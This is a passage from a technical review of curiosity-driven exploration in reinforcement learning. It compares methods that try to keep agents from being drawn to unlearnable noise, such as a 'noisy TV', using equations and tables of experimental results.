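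2. At every step, the network compares the current image with up to 200 others in a memory of the current episode. It gives each pair a score between 0 (far apart) and 1 (close together).
3. The algorithm sorts these scores and takes the one at the 90th percentile, $C$. The highest score would be the obvious choice, but it would depend too much on single mistakes by the network.
4. The reward is $\alpha(0.5 - C)$, where $\alpha$ sets its size. If the reward is high enough, the algorithm adds the image to the memory.

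An image with $C = 0.9$ gives a reward of $-0.4\alpha$, and one with $C = 0.2$ gives $0.3\alpha$. An agent that walks in a circle therefore loses reward on the second lap. The memory starts each episode empty, so the agent can earn reward by exploring the maze again.

To test this with noise, Savinov and colleagues put a television in the lower right quarter of the agent's view, and it stayed there wherever the agent went. In some versions, an extra action switched the television to a picture from a set of 3, 10 or 30 animal pictures. In others, it showed white noise that changed either at every step or only when the agent used the extra action. The agent had two minutes to reach a goal in a random maze as often as possible, scoring 10 points each time. The table gives average scores over 30 runs in mazes where the agent never started in the same room as the goal.

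| Agent | No television | 3 pictures | 10 pictures | 30 pictures | Noise at every step | Noise on action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curiosity | 8.6 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 11.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Reachability, network trained beforehand | 24.7 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Reachability, network trained throughout | 40.5 | 20.5 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 26.0 | 12.5 |
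| Reward for new places on the map | 54.3 | 35.4 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

With any of the televisions, the agent with inverse-dynamics features did worse than the agent with no curiosity. Both reachability agents did better than these two in every condition, but they also lost much of their advantage. With 30 pictures, the reachability agent with a pretrained network scored 7.4, barely more than the agent with no curiosity, which scored 6.3.

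The agent in the bottom row was rewarded based on its true position on the map, so noise could not affect its reward. Its score still fell by about 35 percent, presumably because the television made it harder to find the way. Noise at every step reduced the best reachability agent's score by a similar 36 percent, so this noise may have done little harm to its reward. When that agent could trigger the noise, its score fell by 69 percent.

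The comparison network may have judged elapsed time from the television picture, which would fit these numbers. If the picture changes only when the agent presses a button, two images with the same picture are probably close together in time, and two with different pictures may be further apart. Pressing the button would then make the agent seem to have travelled. Noise that changes at every step gives no such clue, and a set of 3 pictures gives a weaker one than a set of 30, because the same picture soon returns. Both reachability agents did score lower as the number of pictures grew.

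## 2019–2026: telling noise from ignorance

If a robot's reward measured exactly how much it learned from each observation, known as information gain, the robot would soon stop watching a noisy television. Storck and colleagues rewarded a simple form of information gain in 1995, but their agent counted outcomes in a table. Such counts are of little use to a robot with a camera, which hardly ever gets the same image twice. Researchers have since looked for substitutes that neural networks can compute. Each has to estimate how much of a prediction error comes from noise and how much from ignorance.

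### Two coins

Suppose a robot is considering several hypotheses about its world and gives hypothesis $i$ the probability $w_i$. Entropy measures how undecided it is:

$$H(w) = -\sum_i w_i \log_2 w_i .$$

The entropy is 0 if the robot is certain of one hypothesis and 1 bit if two hypotheses are equally likely. The information gain of an observation is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it.

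If the robot knows that a coin is fair, no toss changes its belief about the coin. The entropy of that belief is 0 before and after every toss, so the information gain is always 0. The prediction error stays at 0.25, as it did for Schmidhuber's random lamp.

Now suppose the coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the robot considers both equally likely. If it lands tails, the robot knows that the coin is fair and gains 1 bit. If it lands heads, the probability of two heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the robot gains only 0.08 bits. It expects heads three times out of four, so its expected gain is

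$$0.75 \times 0.08 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.31 \text{ bits}.$$

A single tails settles whether the coin is fair, and after ten heads in a row the robot gives the fair coin a chance of about one in a thousand. Either way, the robot soon has almost nothing left to learn about the coin.

We can get the same 0.31 bits by subtraction. The robot's uncertainty about the next toss is 0.81 bits. If it knew which coin it had, it would still be uncertain by 1 bit for the fair coin and 0 for the other, or 0.5 bits on average. The 0.81 bits include both ignorance and noise, the 0.5 bits are noise alone, and the difference is what the robot can learn. Several practical methods try to estimate this kind of difference.

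### Agents that want only knowledge

A small group of theorists has studied agents whose only goal is knowledge. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that his 2011 agent worked only in deterministic worlds. In a world with randomness, it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

That agent's reward was surprisal, which is high for improbable outcomes. This reward is sensible in a deterministic world. Each hypothesis there predicts exactly one outcome, so the agent is unsure of the outcome only if it is undecided between hypotheses. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the agent's behaviour eventually becomes as good as possible in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate. With noise, an outcome can be improbable even to an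 agent that knows everything about its world.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) changed the reward to information gain. It showed that the new agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran both kinds of agent in small mazes. An agent could sense only whether there were walls next to it, and one tile gave a reward 75 percent of the time. In the simpler version, the agent knew everything except where this tile was. Once it found the tile, it had nothing left to learn, and the rewards were the only unpredictable thing in the maze. The surprisal-seeking agents stayed on the tile. The agent that sought information gain wandered at random, since all actions were now equally worthless to it,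 and so explored slightly more of the maze.

The gap was much wider when the agents also had to learn the layout. In one run, the information-gain agent ignored the payouts and had discovered more than 90 percent of the maze after 440 steps. In *AIXIjs* (2017), the thesis that accompanies the paper, a tile next to the starting point produced random signals. The surprisal-seeking agents watched it constantly and stopped exploring, while the information-gain agent explored normally.

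These agents have to update the probability of every hypothesis after every observation. Even a grid of 6 by 6 tiles, each either a wall or empty, allows about 70 billion layouts. Aslanides and colleagues say that many would exhaust their computer's memory, so they had to restrict what the agent could be uncertain about, or treat each tile separately. They present the agents as models of rational behaviour rather than practical methods.

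A neural network's adjustable settings can serve the same purpose as a list of hypotheses. A method from 2016 called VIME keeps a probability distribution over those settings and rewards the agent according to how much each observation changes the distribution. Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2022) write in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* that this takes an extremely large amount of computation because the network needs an update for every new observation.

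Their cheaper version works with a short summary $z$ of the next reading. One network guesses $z$ before the agent sees the outcome, and another estimates it afterwards. The reward is the distance between the two estimates:

$$r_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,q(z \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\big\|\, p(z \mid s_t, a_t)\,\bigr],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This is information about the next reading, which is not quite the same as information about how the world works. If $z$ includes whether the random lamp is on, then every look at the lamp changes the estimate of $z$ but teaches the robot nothing about the lamp. The training penalizes information in $z$ that the first network could not guess, which may be why the method resisted noise in their tests.

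### Asking several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, replaced the list of hypotheses with five world models. The models start from different random settings, and each trains on a different random sample of the robot's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl\lVert f_i(s_t,a_t) - \bar f(s_t,a_t) \bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

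where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar f$ is their average prediction. If the robot has never opened a drawer, the models have had no reason to agree about what will happen, so the reward is large. With practice they all approach the right answer and the reward fades.

Noise also stops attracting the robot, because all the models approach the same average. Suppose each model predicts the random lamp by averaging its own sample of the lamp's past states. After 10 looks, five models still disagree by about 0.02, and after 1,000 looks by only 0.0002, although each prediction is as wrong as ever. At the wall with two panels, all five would settle on 0.45 of the impact speed, and the robot could leave. Pathak and colleagues also hoped to deal with things that are merely too hard to predict. Their example is a robot arm that plays with a bunch of keys forever because it cannot work out where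 each key will end up.

They tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 was always followed by another 0, and a picture of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s no matter how long training lasted, while disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In a maze with a television and a remote control, agents using disagreement did better than agents using prediction error. Without the television, the two were about equal. Both kinds of agent also received a reward for reaching a goal.

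The same paper includes a trial on a physical robot, a Sawyer arm with three objects on a table. For each action, the robot chose one of about 50,000 points on the table, one of 16 angles, and whether to push or grasp. After 700 training actions, the experimenters gave it objects it had never seen and counted how many of its next 80 actions touched one. The robot that sought disagreement touched an object in about 67 percent of its actions, a robot that acted at random in 17 percent, and a robot that sought prediction error in 1 percent.

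The two robots also learned by different methods, so the reward does not explain all of this difference. Disagreement depends only on the models' predictions, so a computer can calculate which change to an action would increase it, without trying the action. The robot that sought disagreement learned by this direct method, and the one that sought prediction error learned by trial and error. In a simulation of the same task, the direct method alone made learning about ten times faster. The table also held no source of noise, so the trial shows that disagreement can get a real robot to handle objects, but not that it protects the robot from anything unpredictable.

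Five models need more computation than one, and they can all be wrong in the same way. If they all make the same false prediction about something the robot has never tried, the robot has no reason to try it.

Agents rewarded for disagreement can also get stuck on noise that keeps producing new images. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that these agents coped with a noisy television in a simple grid world but got trapped in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where an extra action replaced the game's picture with a random photograph. Random pixels trapped them even more severely. The researchers think the method breaks down when a trap contains too many different states. One likely reason is that the random picture is also the starting point for the next prediction, and the five networks' predictions differ because none of them was trained on that picture.

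### Subtracting an estimate of the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues used a single world model with two outputs. One predicts the average next reading, $\hat\mu$, and the other predicts the variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of each part of the reading around that average. The reward is the squared error minus the predicted variance:

$$r_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat\mu \rVert^2 - \eta \sum_j \hat\sigma_j^2 ,$$

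where $\eta$ sets how much of the variance to subtract. For the random lamp, $\hat\mu$ approaches 0.5 and $\hat\sigma^2$ approaches 0.25, so with $\eta = 1$ the reward is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$.

Nobody tells the network the correct variance. For each part of the reading, with squared error $e$, training minimizes

$$\frac{e}{\hat\sigma^2} + \lambda \log \hat\sigma^2 .$$

Predicting a larger variance makes the first term smaller and the second term larger. Their sum is smallest when $\hat\sigma^2 = \bar e / \lambda$, where $\bar e$ is the average squared error in that situation. If $\lambda$ is 1, the network learns to predict its own average squared error.

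However, the variance output learns to predict errors caused by ignorance as well as those caused by noise. Suppose the robot has just started exploring the drawer and its squared error there is about 0.40. If the variance output learns this number before the world model learns how the drawer moves, the reward drops to zero and the robot leaves too early. The method therefore depends on the world model improving faster than the variance output. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to separate noise from ignorance cleanly, and that the variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious robot needs them most.

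In their experiments, the method usually worked. Adding a television hardly affected exploration in the grid world. In the two video games with a television, the agent did much better than agents that used disagreement, random network distillation or inverse-dynamics features. The method also kept agents out of the trap in Bank Heist, the game with the randomly placed banks. Some agents learned that the police do not chase a player who robs no banks, which left them free to explore. In one run out of five, the agent stopped exploring altogether.

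The method can succeed or fail depending on $\lambda$. The table shows how many new states an agent in the grid world visited, with $\eta$ set to 1.

| $\lambda$ | No television | Television |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 10 | 44 | 3 |

In theory, $\lambda$ should be 1, but with a television that setting failed almost completely. Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain that readings in this grid world are mostly empty, so the network tends to predict little variance. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 raises the estimates, and the researchers clip any negative rewards that result. In Super Mario Bros., changing $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 nearly doubled the distance the agent covered without a television but reduced it by more than a third with one. An engineer who doesn't know how much noise a robot will meet has no good way to choose $\lambda$ in advance.

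### Learning progress from images

Learning progress also returned, in a form that works with images. In the method of Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, which they call Learning Progress Monitoring, the world model trains in rounds, and a second network keeps track of how wrong it used to be:

1. After each action, the algorithm computes $\varepsilon_t$, the logarithm of the world model's average squared error, and stores it with the observation and the action.
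2. When the world model gets its next update, the second network, $g$, trains on the stored errors. It learns to estimate how large the error for a given observation and action was before the update.
3. The reward is the old error, as estimated, minus the new one:

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t .$$

For the random lamp, the old and new errors are the same on average, so the reward averages zero. If an update reduces the error for the drawer from 0.40 to 0.30, the reward is $\log 0.40 - \log 0.30 = 0.29$. A fall from 0.04 to 0.03 gives the same reward, because the difference in logarithms depends only on the ratio of the errors.

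The reward closely resembles Schmidhuber's from 1991, with $g$ in place of the confidence module. It also doesn't require sorting inputs into regions, which made progress hard to measure on images, because the second network can learn which images are alike.

Hou and colleagues prove that, with suitable scaling, their reward is never smaller than the information gain, and that each is zero when the other is. The proof assumes that the noise is bell-shaped and equally strong everywhere, which is the one kind of noise that does not harm an error-seeking robot. The bound also does not limit how far the reward can exceed the information gain. The case for using the method where noise varies from place to place therefore rests on the experiments.

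In a version of the test with handwritten digits, the reward for both the predictable and the random pictures faded after about 150 training steps. With noise subtraction this took about 400 steps, and until then the random pictures earned more, so an agent would have favoured them. A third method, which rewards an agent for getting far from the situations it remembers, rewarded the random pictures more throughout.

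The next test was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one condition, a wall of the middle room showed random pixels, and in another, the agent could replace its view with a random photograph by standing still. Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places in both, with 1,434 in the first and 1,340 in the second. Hou and colleagues write that it also led in the maze without noise, but in their figure the method based on remembered situations did best there, with 1,276 places. The overall average for Learning Progress Monitoring implies that it visited about 1,269. The difference is tiny, but it means the new method led only when there was noise.

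They also used MountainCar, a standard simulation in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. They measured what share of the car's 100 possible combinations of position and speed the agent reached. In the noisy version, an extra control freezes the car and replaces its readings with random numbers.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative fall |
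|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Distance from remembered situations | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Change from one situation to the next | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

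Learning Progress Monitoring's score fell the least when noise was added, partly because it started lower, at fifth of seven. With noise it was 6 points ahead of disagreement, but that lead could be chance, because there were only five runs and its results typically varied by about 15 points from run to run. The drop for inverse-dynamics features, from 91 to 13 percent, is far too large to be chance.

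Mazzaglia and colleagues had used almost the same test three years earlier, with eight runs per method. Their agent's coverage fell from 92 percent to 82 percent when the extra control froze the car, and to 87 percent when the car kept rolling. With disagreement as the reward, coverage fell from 91 percent to 69 and 77 percent in the same two cases. Inverse-dynamics features again did badly, at 29 and 17 percent. Both groups found that noise ruined the same rewards, but Hou and colleagues found a larger loss for disagreement.

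### Subtracting the error that will remain

When a network learns something new, it may get worse at things it learned before. In Curiosity-Critic, Bhaskara and Wang wanted to reward each training step for the world model's total improvement on everything the agent had seen so far. Computing this directly would mean retesting the model on all of that experience after every step.

Most of that work cancels out. Take one past event $i$, and let $e_i(t)$ be the error the world model would make on it at time $t$. If the event happened at time $i$ and training ends at time $T$, the improvements add up to

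$$[e_i(i) - e_i(i+1)] + [e_i(i+1) - e_i(i+2)] + \dots + [e_i(T) - e_i(T+1)] = e_i(i) - e_i(T+1).$$

If later improvements count as much as early ones, the event's total contribution is the error when it happened minus the error left after training. For a drawer with an error of 0.40 now and 0.02 after training, the contribution is 0.38. For noise, it averages zero once the world model has learned the average outcome.

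Nobody can know the final error in advance, so another network, the critic, estimates it. After each action, the world model trains on the outcome, and the critic learns to predict the error that remains just after this training step. The reward is the world model's error before the step minus the critic's estimate $\phi$:

$$r_t = e(s_t, a_t) - \phi(s_t, a_t).$$

Both of Schmidhuber's 1991 rewards then seem to rest on crude guesses about the final error. Rewarding error in effect amounts to assuming that the final error will be zero, while rewarding one step of improvement amounts to assuming that it will equal the error right after that step.

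The critic's mistakes are partly self-correcting. If it underestimates the noise somewhere, the reward there stays high, so the agent keeps returning and collects the data the critic needs to improve its estimate. An overestimate is harder to correct because it keeps the agent away from the place where it would collect that data.

### Testing the rewards of 1991

Bhaskara and Wang compared these rewards in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell showed the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Every cell in the left half had its own fixed pattern, while those in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the boundary and took 35,000 steps. The table shows the world model's final error on the left half, averaged over five runs.

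| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, given the pattern | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One step of improvement | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic with a table | 1.91 |
| Curiosity-Critic with a neural network | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, told the true noise level | 1.74 |

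A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07. The error-seeking agent therefore finished with no useful knowledge of the left half, since it was spending all its time in the right half within a few thousand steps. This experiment directly tested Schmidhuber's prediction, which the 1991 paper had not done, and the prediction held.

The result for one-step improvement supports Oudeyer and colleagues' objection that a single comparison depends too much on chance. It is not evidence against Schmidhuber's original system, because that system's confidence module averaged over many errors.

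Random network distillation did well when its networks received the agent's position, because positions become familiar. It failed when they received the random pattern of 200 pixels, which practically never repeats. A robot with a camera is closer to the second case.

Visit counts, which reward the agent for going to cells it has seldom visited, did surprisingly badly. Bhaskara and Wang point out that counts don't reflect whether a cell is learnable, but neither does random movement, which did far better. Part of the problem may be how the controller learned from a reward that kept changing, so this result is weak evidence about visit counts in general.

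Curiosity-Critic with a neural network was also the fastest. Its error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for the better version of random network distillation and 34,400 for one step of improvement. In the last 5,000 steps, it spent 71 percent of its time in the learnable half, compared with 95 percent for the version given the true noise level.

The grid was an easy test because the critic's input included each cell's column and all the noise lay on one side of a straight line, so a few cells were enough to learn where the noise was. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method on images or robots. They also left out disagreement, because it needs several world models, so the experiment does not show whether the critic or disagreement works better.

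### Simulated arms that learn to see

In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) used a related subtraction on simulated robot arms. They wanted an arm to collect images that would improve its own vision. A fixed camera filmed an industrial arm with a human-like hand. One network compressed and reconstructed each image, and a world model predicted the next compressed image from the current one and the arm's action.

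The arm could receive a reward for images that were hard to reconstruct, for movements with results that were hard to predict, or for both. Simple prediction error favoured large, jerky movements, because they change the image most. Zarifis and colleagues therefore trained another network, $b$, to estimate the usual error for each situation and action from slightly older data. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithms finite, the adjusted reward is

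$$r_t = \max\bigl(0,\; \log e_t - \log b_t\bigr).$$

A large movement with its usual large error now earns nothing. The arm gets a reward only when the error is larger than usual.

They compared five strategies over 10 million simulated steps. The measure was the error in reconstructing 3,000 images of the arm in random positions.

| Strategy | Reconstruction error (× 10⁻⁴) | Compared with images only |
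|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 4.08 | 25.9% worse |
| Images that are hard to reconstruct | 3.24 | – |
| Prediction error | 3.12 | 3.7% better |
| Hard images and prediction error | 3.02 | 6.8% better |
| Hard images and adjusted prediction error | 2.77 | 14.5% better |

With the adjusted reward, the arm took about 4 million steps to reach the level it reached after 10 million with the reward for hard images. It also moved more smoothly than with simple prediction error. When the experimenters added objects to the scene, the arm pushed the objects further, by up to 17.9 centimetres in an average round compared with 12.2. Repeated runs of the main experiment typically differed by 2 to 4 percent, so the 14.5 percent gain looks real, while the 3.7 percent gain from prediction error alone might be due to chance.

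Even simple prediction error was useful here, as expected in a scene that contained little except the robot. Zarifis and colleagues report no test with a source of noise, and their formula may keep rewarding it. Suppose a noisy signal produces errors of 0.1 and 0.4 equally often, and $b$ settles at the average, 0.25. The larger error gives a reward of $\log(0.4/0.25) = 0.47$, and the smaller one gives zero because the formula cuts off negative values. The average reward for looking at the noise therefore stays at about 0.24 per look indefinitely. Kaplan and Oudeyer's 2003 reward had the same weakness.

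The formula also works in the opposite way to Learning Progress Monitoring, which rewards an error that is smaller than it used to be. If the arm is steadily getting better at predicting a movement, its error will usually be below the older estimate, and the adjusted reward will be zero.

### Do people avoid the unlearnable?

Hou and colleagues modelled their method on people. They cite a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues as evidence that people monitor their own learning progress when they explore, and they conclude that this protects people from noise. But people can notice that they are not learning and still carry on. The experiment with 8-month-olds, in which information gain predicted their looking better than surprise did, is consistent with the claim about progress. However, the infants' task had a pattern to find, so it did not show how long they would have watched pure noise. Mavor-Parker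 and colleagues built on a theory that the brain chemical acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, but they note that nobody knows whether this means uncertainty from noise or from ignorance, and they propose an animal experiment to find out. People may well avoid what they cannot learn, but this evidence is too indirect to settle how a robot should do so.

### The first few looks

However a robot computes its reward, it needs repeated observations to tell noise from ignorance. A lamp that strictly alternates between on and off is perfectly learnable. A random lamp will also alternate over four looks one time in eight, so the robot cannot yet be sure which kind it is watching. Over ten looks, the chance falls to one in 512. The robot is right to be interested at first, because it has something to learn, and information gain rewards that learning.

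The practical methods err in both directions during this period. In the test with handwritten digits, noise subtraction gave the random pictures a different reward from the predictable ones for hundreds of steps. In the grid world, the critic's estimate of the noise in the right half was within 5 percent after about 400 steps. But its estimate for the learnable half also rose for roughly the first 500 steps, because the world model was still making large errors there. The critic counted the world model's ignorance as noise, which made the learnable cells look less worthwhile than they were.

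This period comes only once in a grid that never changes, but a robot in a kitchen keeps meeting new things. It has to go through the period again with each one, unless its networks can generalize from a curtain it has already learned to ignore to a new one.

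## 2020–2026: hidden causes and learners that are too weak

A prediction error that practice can't remove can still disappear if the robot gets a new sensor, a memory or a better learner. Suppose the wall has two panels that look alike, and the robot gets a feeler that touches the wall just before impact and can tell the two materials apart. The world model can then learn a separate bounce for each panel, and the squared error falls from 0.0225 to zero.

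Memory can do the same without a new sensor. A robot that backs straight off and drives forward again hits the same panel, so it can predict the second bounce from the first. If it also moves along the wall, it has to remember where each panel is, but it makes the error of 0.0225 only once per panel. An error-seeking robot with such a memory would soon have no reason to stay at the wall. Memory doesn't help predict white noise, because each value is independent of all earlier ones.

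### Curiosity with a memory

Two projects from 2026 build memory into the reward. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) rewards an agent for finding behaviour that has not appeared earlier in the same session. Since the agent sees only part of its environment, it has to infer from its history what it has already fully explored. A robot facing two identical drawers, for example, needs memory to know which one it has already explored. The novelty score comes from code coverage, a record of which parts of a program have run, so the method has little to do with noisy sensors.

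*CIG-RL* (2026) is about finding a hidden source from noisy measurements. The agent maintains many guesses about the source and updates them after each measurement. A curiosity network predicts how the whole set will change, and the agent gets an extra reward when the prediction is wrong. Once the guesses agree, one odd measurement hardly changes them, so noise should bring little reward. Early in the search, however, the change depends partly on an unpredictable measurement, so the agent still gets some reward for noise.

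### Working out afterwards what happened

In *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues proposed a remedy that doesn't require the robot to predict hidden causes. Their example is a bet on a hidden die roll. If you bet on 6 and lose, you could not have predicted the loss, but you can deduce afterwards that the die showed a number from 1 to 5. Given that fact, the rules fully explain the loss, so another bet would teach you nothing. Someone who doesn't know the rules could not make this deduction, so they may learn something from another bet.

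Jarrett and colleagues therefore reward an agent for outcomes that it cannot explain even in hindsight. They treat every outcome as the result of three things:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, z_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ the action and $z_{t+1}$ an unseen factor that contains all the randomness. The method works like this:

1. The agent acts and observes the outcome.
2. A generator network receives the situation, the action and the outcome, and produces an estimate of $z$, a list of 256 numbers.
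3. The world model reconstructs the outcome from the situation, the action and $z$.
4. A critic network tests whether $z$ contains information about the situation or the action. It tries to pick out the right $z$ from a set that also includes 31 from other moments, and the generator learns to make this impossible.
5. The reward is the error left over in the reconstruction:

$$r_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t, z_{t+1}) \rVert^2 .$$

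The full reward has a second term for any information that the critic detects, but this term hardly affected how the agents explored.

Without the critic, $z$ could be a copy of the outcome. The error would then drop to zero everywhere, and the agent would have no reason to explore. At the wall with two panels, $z$ may contain the fact that the robot kept 0.6 of its speed, because that is equally likely at any impact speed, but not the fact that it rolled back half a metre, because that would suggest a fast impact. The world model still has to learn how the distance depends on the speed, and the robot gets a reward until it has. After that the reward is zero, although the robot still cannot predict any bounce in advance.

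Jarrett and colleagues prove that the full reward, with suitable weights, is never smaller than the gap between the true probabilities and the ones the world model has learned. The reward reaches zero when the networks are as good as they can be, provided they can represent the world exactly, which a learner that is too weak can't do.

### How well hindsight worked

Jarrett and colleagues tested hindsight by adding it to BYOL-Explore, an agent that seeks errors in predicting features of future images. In a small maze, the agent saw only the 5-by-5 block of squares around it and received no task reward. They ran each condition three times and counted how many of four checkpoints the agent reached.

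| Maze | Prediction error | Random network distillation | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise on the way | All four | All four | All four |
| Blocks that move at random | Hardly more than two | All four | All four |
| Random pixels over a quarter of the images | Worse than with the blocks | Worse than with the blocks | As good, but slightly slower |
| Random pixels whenever the agent does nothing | Chose the noise endlessly | Much worse | As good as without noise |

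The results in Atari games were similar. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no reward from the game, the original agent made almost no progress, while the one with hindsight discovered most of the rooms. It still found about 25 percent fewer rooms and scored about 75 percent lower than it did without sticky actions. Jarrett and colleagues explain that hindsight removes the attraction to noise but doesn't make it easier to control a player when some commands have no effect. Hindsight helped in most of the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, but the team ran each of these comparisons only once.

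In Bank Heist, the original agent got stuck on the randomly placed banks and the bombs, and the agent with hindsight scored far more. After 1.2 million training steps, an agent that received both hindsight curiosity and the game's rewards had almost 20,000 points, compared with 2,000 for one with curiosity alone, but the purely curious agent later overtook the one that received both. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that curiosity encourages an agent to survive long enough to reach the unfamiliar maze in each new city, while the game's rewards encourage risky robberies in the current one.

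Some predictable information still leaked into $z$, and the leftover error shrank but did not reach zero. The length of $z$ also matters, because a list that is too short cannot hold all the noise and a very long one may slow learning. Jarrett and colleagues used 256 numbers everywhere without tuning the length. They left robots for future work.

They also expect $z$ to absorb errors that arise because the world model is too simple. This helps the agent get away from things it cannot learn, but the agent then treats a wall with stripes too fine for it to learn the same way as a random one.

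### When the hidden factor lasts

Jarrett and colleagues want to reward knowledge of how the world works in general, but not of how it "happens to be". This makes sense for a die, because one throw doesn't affect the next. But the material of a panel or the weight of a box is also a fact about how the world happens to be, and the robot will need it again.

How the robot handles such facts depends on its memory. If $s_t$ contains only the current readings, the type of panel is independent of them, so $z$ can supply it after every bounce. The robot then leaves without learning where the panels are. BYOL-Explore, however, includes a summary of everything the agent has seen and done. This makes the second bounce off a panel predictable from the first, so the critic no longer allows $z$ to contain the type of panel. The world model has to learn to use its memory, and the robot gets a reward until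 the model does.

By then, the robot has learned that panels keep their properties. When it meets a new wall, $z$ fully explains the first bounce, so the robot gets no reward for finding out what this wall is made of, however useful that would be.

Other rewards can also make an agent miss a fact it could easily discover. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent can inspect it, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently turns off a display. Or it can skip the inspection and play with the display, which shows random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows.

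An agent that inspects the machine loses no knowledge, because it could generate equally good random digits and colours itself. An agent that plays can never be sure a silent alarm will stay silent. But each look at the active display brings 1 bit of surprisal, however long the agent has watched. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent that maximizes surprisal always skips the inspection, no matter how it discounts future rewards. The same is true of an agent that maximizes its influence on what it will observe, and of one that seeks rarely seen observations for at least 64 steps. Some forms of information gain also fail in their examples. If the number of possible worlds is finite, total undiscounted information gain always favours the better way of exploring.

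### Experiments that reveal a hidden property

A robot can look for actions that expose hidden properties instead of explaining them afterwards. In *Causal Curiosity* (2020), Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues had a simulated three-fingered robot handle blocks that differed in mass, size and shape. How far a pushed block moves depends on all three and on friction, so a push reveals little about any one of them. If the robot grasps a block firmly and lifts, only the block's mass determines whether it leaves the ground.

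The robot had to find such actions itself:

1. A planner proposes sequences of movements.
2. The robot tries each sequence on every block, always from the same starting position.
3. The algorithm sorts the resulting movements into two groups. The more accurately the two groups describe the movements, the higher the reward.
4. The planner proposes new sequences similar to the best ones.
5. After separating heavy blocks from light ones, for example, the robot looks for another experiment within each group, which might separate large from small.

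Without any reward for lifting, the robot learned to grasp and lift blocks to sort them by mass. In some runs it used a wall of its enclosure for support. It distinguished spheres from cubes by gently rolling them. It learned to lift when the experimenters gave it only the block's height, and to push when they gave it only one horizontal coordinate. In another simulation, a running robot with a variable body mass learned to do a front flip.

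Learning a skill this way took about 2.5 times less data than learning a similar one from a task reward. Robots that were later given the results of the experiments were better at placing blocks with new masses and sizes than robots that had trained on the same blocks without this information. However, adding the curiosity reward to the task reward during training made performance worse, because the two rewards favored different behavior. Arana-Catania (2025) uses the same technique to find the robot arm movements that best reveal an object's mass or friction.

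The robot can tell the wall's two panels apart with a gentle tap. After hitting the wall at 0.2 m/s, it rolls back 6 centimetres in one second from one panel and 12 from the other. Hitting the wall five times faster would increase the prediction error but reveal nothing more about the material.

The method handles random outcomes poorly because the reward does not depend on whether the same block behaves the same way twice. If a robot repeated the earlier experiment with the ping-pong ball and the cup but dropped a different ball each time, the hits and misses would form two neat groups and might look like two kinds of ball. Repeating each trial with the same ball would expose the mistake. The method also needs many objects to compare and a way to return to the same starting position, which is easy in a simulator but much harder in a kitchen.

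### A lamp that only looks random

A learner that is too weak can mistake a simple rule for noise. A linear congruential generator, a common way to produce pseudo-random numbers, computes each number from the previous one:

$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m,$$

where "mod $m$" means the remainder after division by $m$. With $a = 5$, $c = 3$ and $m = 16$, and starting from 1, the sequence begins 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14. Suppose a lamp is on whenever the number is 8 or more. Over 16 steps, it is off, on, on, on, off, on, on, on, on, off, off, off, on, off, off, off, and then the pattern repeats.

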